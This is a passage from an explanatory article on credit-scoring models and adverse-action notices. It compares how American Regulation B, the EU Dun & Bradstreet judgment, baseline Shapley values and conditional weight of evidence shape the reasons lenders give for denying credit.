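| California house prices | 48,866 | 44,971 | 8% lower |
| Miami house prices | 91,777 | 82,325 | 10% lower |
| Brazilian house prices | 3,327 | 2,303 | 31% lower |
| Auction verification | 1,738 | 369 | 79% lower |

These results come from a single train-test split of each dataset, so the small differences could easily reverse with a different split. The difference on the auction data is large enough that a reversal is unlikely.

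Results also differ between credit datasets. In the tests by Kanziga and colleagues, XGBoost's AUC was higher than the scorecard's by 0.056 on the Taiwanese data and by 0.019 on the survey. But the scorecard had no pair terms, and its builders required risk to only rise or only fall as each continuous input increased. Some of the gap may come from that requirement, so the gap doesn't measure how far an EBM would have fallen short of XGBoost.

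It is therefore reasonable to start by assuming that black boxes gain too little on tabular data, especially in classification, but a lender has to test this on its own borrowers. Even a large gap doesn't prove that a black box is necessary. On the auction data, the separable model reduced the typical error to 624, closing about 80% of the gap between the EBM and the best ensemble. However, that version could contain up to 20 products, and few readers could work out a prediction from them.

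## Explaining credit denials with points

A lender that replaces its scorecard with a more accurate model still has to tell rejected applicants why it turned them down. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require this. Denial notices are a hard case for additive explanations because the law requires accurate reasons, a notice has room for only a few, and applicants can't check them against the model.

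### What American law requires

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues Regulation B and publishes an official interpretation of it. According to *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it denies credit, it must give specific reasons or tell the applicant that they have a right to them. The reasons "must relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

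If a lender denies credit based on a scoring system, it may name only factors that the system scored, and it must name every factor that was a principal reason. It must give the actual reason even when applicants may not see how that reason, such as the age of a car, relates to repaying a loan. Ticking the closest reason on a standard form isn't enough. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation's Appendix C, a lender that considers only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

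The interpretation also covers decisions that depend on more than the score. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses the loan, the reasons the lender gives must come from what the officer reviewed. If a bankruptcy leads to automatic refusal, the lender must give the bankruptcy as a reason.

No rule sets the number of reasons a lender must give, but the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help. The lender also does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can list "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short.

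The CFPB describes two acceptable methods for selecting reasons. Both identify the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below an average. One uses the average among applicants who scored at or slightly above the passing mark, and the other uses the average among all applicants. Any other method that produces substantially similar results to either one is also acceptable.

The two methods can rank the reasons for a denial differently, even on a scorecard. The applicant with 531 points on the worked card has −26 for utilisation, +17 for late payments and −20 for file age. Suppose the cutoff is 545, and applicants just above it average 0, −5 and −7 on these inputs. The applicant is then 26 points short of that average on utilisation and 13 short on file age, so utilisation comes first. File age came first in the earlier comparison with the average of all applicants. A lender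 could therefore put either reason first and still follow an official example.

Both examples also assume that each factor has its own score. This is true of a scorecard, but a model with interactions has no such scores until someone decides how to divide the joint effects among the factors.

### Recent changes to the rules

In 2022, the CFPB issued a circular stating that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to decisions made by complex algorithms. It issued another circular on these notices in 2023. Shanklin and colleagues report that the agency withdrew both in 2025, along with much of its other guidance. The withdrawal left the regulation and its official interpretation in force, and neither exempts complex models.

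The agency then changed Regulation B itself. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists three changes that took effect on 21 July 2026. The rule eliminates the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its unequal results. It also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts special-purpose credit programmes. Shanklin and colleagues note that the rule keeps the notice duty and the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic.

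Two lawsuits challenge the rule's three changes, but not the duty to give reasons. The plaintiffs in Washington didn't ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027 (Mondaq, *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*). Rouzer (2026) announced the other suit, filed in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026, in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

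Congress required notices mainly to discourage discrimination and to help applicants improve their record or correct mistakes in it. The theory was that lenders who must explain themselves are less likely to discriminate. Shanklin and colleagues argue that both purposes require faithful reasons. Otherwise, a lender that refused someone because of a protected characteristic could hide this behind a harmless-looking factor.

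### The European judgment

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a similar question in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet was unfavourable. European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

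The Court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people to what extent different data would have led to a different result. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must submit the information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

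Following the Court's suggestion, a lender using the worked card might tell the applicant that utilisation between 30% and 70% would have raised the score from 531 to 557, above the cutoff of 545. An American notice could list only "credit utilisation" and "length of credit history". Both explanations must be true of the actual decision, but the European one also includes a claim about how changing an input would have affected the score, which an American notice doesn't need.

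### The Wells Fargo procedure

Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo developed their procedure for American denial notices, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The lender picks an approved reference, takes the difference in the log-odds of default between the declined applicant and the reference, and divides it among the inputs. A higher score is now worse because it means a higher risk of default.

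For a GAM, the contributions are the differences in shape functions described earlier. Averaging them over applicants just above the cutoff gives the same shortfalls as the CFPB's near-passing method. For other models, Nair and colleagues use baseline Shapley values, the version with a fixed reference.

The simplest case is a linear model with one interaction, b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₁₂x₁x₂. The contribution of x₁ is

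(change in x₁) × (b₁ + b₁₂ × average of the applicant's and the reference's x₂)

The formula uses the effect x₁ would have if x₂ were halfway between its values in the two cases, even if no reference case or applicant has that value. For a model of any form with K inputs, the calculation takes 2^K model runs, or about a million for 20 inputs, which Nair and colleagues consider manageable.

They tested the method on simulated data for 50,000 credit card customers with ten inputs. The model was a neural network in which, for each of six inputs, predicted risk could only rise or only fall as the input increased. Its AUC on new cases was 0.797, slightly better than the 0.787 of an unrestricted network. The lender in the example declines anyone with a predicted default risk above 25%. The reference, which has a predicted risk of 1.6%, is the 75th percentile of each input, with the scale for credit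 age reversed so that a higher value means a shorter history.

The first declined applicant had a predicted risk of 29.4%. Credit age accounted for 59.5% of the difference from the reference, and credit inquiries in the past 12 months for 31.2%. The choice of reference limits how informative this example is. The applicant missed the cutoff by only 0.22 units of log-odds, but the explanation covers the full difference of 3.24 from the reference, so it mostly explains why this applicant is riskier than someone far inside the approved region.

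The second applicant, with a risk of 85.8%, shows the effect of grouping inputs. Three of the ten inputs measure late payments and are strongly correlated. Switching one without the others can create an applicant unlike any in the data, for whom the model may be unreliable, so Nair and colleagues also calculate contributions for groups of related inputs.

| Reason | Contribution, separate inputs | Contribution, grouped inputs |
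|---|---|---|
| Accounts 30 days late | 1.850 | |
| Accounts 60 days late | 0.984 | |
| Amount past due | 1.712 | |
| All late payments | | 4.476 |
| Credit age | 1.565 | 1.785 |

With separate inputs, a notice with two reasons would mention late payments twice and omit credit age. Grouping the inputs would make the notice name both. Grouping also raises the contribution of credit age, even though credit age is alone in its group, because the calculation then uses different combinations of the other inputs.

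Nair and colleagues also object to models whose scores jump, including ordinary scorecards, because they think no lender could justify the jump to an applicant. Two almost identical applicants on either side of a boundary can differ by a fixed number of points. This is a reasonable complaint about the model, but the explanation is still accurate, since the worked card does take off 26 points when utilisation passes 70%. A smooth score wouldn't remove the problem entirely, because any cutoff makes the decision itself jump.

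### Faults that count only together

Shanklin and colleagues examined whether the procedure picks the right reasons when a model contains interactions. In their example, a short credit history and high utilisation raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Delinquency (being behind on payments) raises them by 3 and recent inquiries by 2.5, whatever the other inputs are. The reference has none of these faults.

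Since neither fault has any effect without the other, baseline Shapley values divide the 4 equally between history and utilisation. Both then rank below delinquency and inquiries, so a notice with two reasons omits history and utilisation. Yet correcting either one alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either fault on the notice. If the applicant had to lower the log-odds by 3.5 to get the loan, correcting utilisation would be enough, but correcting delinquency wouldn't. And if the utilisation figure was a reporting error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

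Shanklin and colleagues show that ranking faults instead by the effect of correcting each one alone fails in the opposite case, where a model applies a single penalty if at least one of two faults is present. An applicant with both faults would keep the penalty after correcting either one, so this ranking scores both faults at zero. The table shows both rankings for each case, with a joint effect of 4.

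| Fault | Shapley value, both needed | Effect of correcting it alone, both needed | Shapley value, either enough | Effect of correcting it alone, either enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short history | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The Shapley values are the same in both cases, although the applicant would need different advice. But if the penalty for having either fault were 7, it would be the largest in the application, and a ranking by single corrections would still put both faults last. That would be worse than omitting useful advice, because it would be hard to reconcile with the rule against leaving out a principal reason.

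To locate the disagreement, Shanklin and colleagues rewrite the Wells Fargo procedure as a test of notices. For a notice N that names k factors, the test replaces various sets D of the applicant's factors with the reference's values and calculates

correlation between the drop in log-odds and (number of factors in both N and D) / k

A notice does well if the log-odds tend to drop more when D contains more of the factors it names. If the sets have the same weights as in the regression that produces Shapley values, the test ranks notices of a given length as the procedure does. With four factors, replacements of one factor get 36% of the total weight, replacements of two 27% and replacements of three 36%. Putting all the weight on replacements of one factor would instead give the ranking by single corrections, so the two rankings differ in which changes to the application they count.

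Shanklin and colleagues find good grounds for choosing a reference close to the cutoff. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, one of the CFPB's examples uses near-passing applicants, and people who want to qualify need to know where they fell short. They find no similar agreement about how to treat interactions. Dividing joint effects avoids counting the same 4 units twice, but helping applicants means giving priority to faults whose correction would make a large difference. The regulation doesn't say which consideration should decide the order.

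The European Court's suggestion fits the second aim better because it concerns how different data would have changed the result. It doesn't require changing one input at a time, so a lender could also explain that the penalty disappears only if the applicant corrects both faults. In the American example, a notice with four reasons would list all four faults, though the applicant still wouldn't learn from it which to correct first.

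### What an input adds to the rest of the record

A lender might prefer to ask how much an input reveals about default. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, from October 2026, Sudjianto and Burakov adapt the weight of evidence to answer this for a single applicant. Sudjianto was also one of the authors of the Wells Fargo procedure. The ordinary weight is the same for everyone in a range, while the conditional version depends on the rest of the applicant's record:

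conditional weight = log-odds of default given the whole record − log-odds given the record without the input

Suppose applicants with the same payment history, file age and other entries as this applicant have a 10% risk of default, and learning this applicant's credit use raises the estimate to 20%. The odds rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, so the conditional weight is ln 2.25, or 0.81. The 10% is an average over the levels of credit use found among people with otherwise similar records, not the risk for someone who uses no credit.

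These weights need not add up to the evidence in the whole record. If a file lists the same delinquency twice, removing either entry loses no information, because the other still records it. Both weights are therefore zero, even though the delinquency is informative. Sudjianto and Burakov call this redundancy.

The opposite case is synergy, where two entries are informative only in combination. For example, two independent yes-or-no entries might each be equally likely to be yes or no, with a default risk of 20% if they differ and 5% if they match. Someone who knows only one entry would estimate the risk at 12.5%. For an applicant whose entries differ, adding either entry to the other raises the log-odds of default by 0.56. Each entry therefore gets a weight of 0.56, and the two weights add up to twice the evidence in the record. Shapley values average each entry's contribution over the orders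 in which the entries could be learned, which restores the correct total and divides it equally.

To measure how well lenders could estimate conditional weights, Sudjianto and Burakov simulated credit files for which they could calculate the true weights. Three hidden characteristics, financial stress, credit maturity and the tendency to seek credit, generated six groups of inputs. A known formula then set each applicant's risk of default. In this formula, a young credit file lowers the risk for people who use much of their credit. They ran the simulation five times with 300,000 records each and used separate records for fitting and testing. The average default rate was 8.7%.

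They compared two main ways of estimating the weights from boosted trees. One trains a second model without the input and compares the two predictions. The other, called projection, trains the second model to predict the full model's probabilities from the remaining inputs. The table gives the typical errors and how much the true weights vary between applicants.

| Group of inputs | Standard deviation of true weights | Error, separate models | Error, projection |
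|---|---|---|---|
| Revolving credit | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Delinquency | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| File age | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Credit seeking | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Instalment debt | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Public record | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

Projection was more accurate than separate models for every group, and the estimates for revolving credit and delinquency are good enough to tell applicants apart. For instalment debt, guessing zero for everyone would give an error of 0.10. Projection barely improves on that, and separate models do worse, as does a third method that counts defaults among applicants with similar records.

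The ordinary weight of evidence largely missed the interaction involving file age. Among applicants using more than half of their credit, the true conditional weight averaged −0.45 for files younger than four years and +0.25 for older ones. Projection gave −0.41 and +0.23, while the ordinary weights averaged +0.08 and 0. But the full model in this simulation was very accurate, and projection copies its predictions, so the experiment doesn't show how projection would perform with a model that had missed the interaction.

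Among declined applicants, the conditional weights summed to between 0.74 and 0.88 on average, while the total evidence was between 1.39 and 1.58. Much of the information in the six groups overlaps because five partly reflect financial stress or credit seeking, and the sixth, file age, is slightly related to stress. Real lenders also see repayment only for people they approved, which can distort the weights. In the simulation, an earlier approval policy raised the weights for revolving credit and delinquency by an average of 0.54 and 0.74 among declined applicants, because the approved borrowers used for comparison were safer.

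### One applicant, two leading reasons

Sudjianto and Burakov also used the simulation to test how the choice of reference affects the reasons for a denial. The lender declined the riskiest 20% of applicants. For 400 declined applicants in each repetition, the researchers calculated baseline Shapley values for the six groups against 50 applicants just inside the cutoff. They chose these 50 either at random or by how often the model's trees sorted them together with the declined applicant.

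The choice of references changed the leading reason for 32% of the declined applicants. Errors in the model mattered much less. With the same references, the fitted model and the true formula agreed on the leading reason for 93% of applicants, and models from two other software libraries agreed with the fitted model for at least 94%.

One of these applicants had a serious delinquency from the previous month and was using 53% of a credit limit of about $31,000.

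| | Applicant | Random references | Similar references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit utilisation | 53% | 53% | 27% |
| Accounts at least 30 days late | 1 | 0.58 | 1 |
| Accounts at least 90 days late | 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Age of oldest account, in months | 294 | 81 | 181 |
| Contribution of delinquency | | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Contribution of revolving credit | | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Contribution of file age | | +0.40 | 0.00 |
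| Total difference, all six groups | | 1.76 | 1.75 |

Delinquency is the top reason when the applicant is compared with random references, because only 54% of them have a delinquency and they use as much of their credit as the applicant does. Revolving credit becomes the top reason with similar references, who all have a delinquency but use much less of their credit. Both explanations are complete and describe the same model. The researchers picked this applicant because the change between explanations was unusually large. The true conditional weights were 2.01 for delinquency and 1.05 for revolving credit, so both were bad signs about this applicant, but the weights don't determine which reference the lender should use.

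The CFPB's example uses averages over applicants near the passing score, so it supports a broad sample more directly than a matched one. Matching is unlikely to give "substantially similar" results if it changes the leading reason for about a third of applicants. It may produce more useful advice, though. Someone with a past delinquency can't undo it, but can learn that people with a similar history got approved by using less of their credit.

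### Results on FICO's home-equity data

The same paper applied these methods to FICO's data on home-equity lines of credit. Removing files without credit bureau information left 9,443 records with 21 inputs in six groups. The researchers set a cutoff that approved half the applicants, so the refusals are hypothetical. Over ten random splits of the data, the model's AUC was between 0.78 and 0.81.

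Delinquency was the leading reason for 39% of declined applicants, revolving credit for 32% and file age for 20%. The average contributions to the refusal were close to the average conditional weights for delinquency (0.37 against 0.30) and revolving credit (0.36 against 0.33). The true weights are unknown here, so the researchers could check only whether their methods agreed. Estimates from separate models and from projection correlated at 0.87 for revolving credit and 0.84 for delinquency, but only 0.50 for the number and mix of accounts and 0.35 for instalment debt. Even the high correlations are weak evidence of accuracy, because both methods use the same full model and its errors can affect both.

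The data also contain overlapping information. Sudjianto and Burakov measure how informative a group is by the average weight among defaulters minus the average among other borrowers. The six groups' separate scores add up to 1.83, but the whole record scores only 1.32. The number and mix of accounts scores 0.24 alone but adds just 0.04 once the other groups are known. A lender could drop this group from the model and lose little information, but as long as the model uses it, the group can be a reason for a refusal.

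### What the lender still has to decide

American law requires reasons that are true of the decision, even where other ways of assigning points would reveal more about borrowers. Shapley values with conditional draws can give points to inputs that the model ignores, and naming one of these in a notice would break the rule that reasons must relate to factors the lender actually scored. Conditional weights are also unsuitable because they would give zero to both copies of a duplicated delinquency, even if a model deducted points for each. Sudjianto and Burakov themselves state that these weights are not reasons for a refusal.

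The rules give much less guidance on what makes a reason "principal". Besides choosing a reference and a way to treat interactions, lenders have to decide which inputs to group. In the example by Shanklin and colleagues, a lender that grouped credit history with utilisation would give the group 4 units and name it first. However, under Appendix C, lenders that consider two factors separately should disclose them separately, so a vague label such as "credit profile" might not be acceptable. The lender could instead name both factors in the notice and state that it counted them together.

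Wording can mislead an applicant even when the lender has selected the reasons correctly. Against the random references, the simulated applicant's second reason was file age, with +0.40. The applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, and the model counted this long history against the applicant because of an interaction the researchers had built in. A notice listing "length of credit history" would accurately name a factor in the score, and the CFPB doesn't require more detail, but almost any reader would conclude that the history was too short. The lender could prevent this by stating the direction of the effect, or by following Nair and colleagues' advice to build a model in which a longer history can never count against an applicant.
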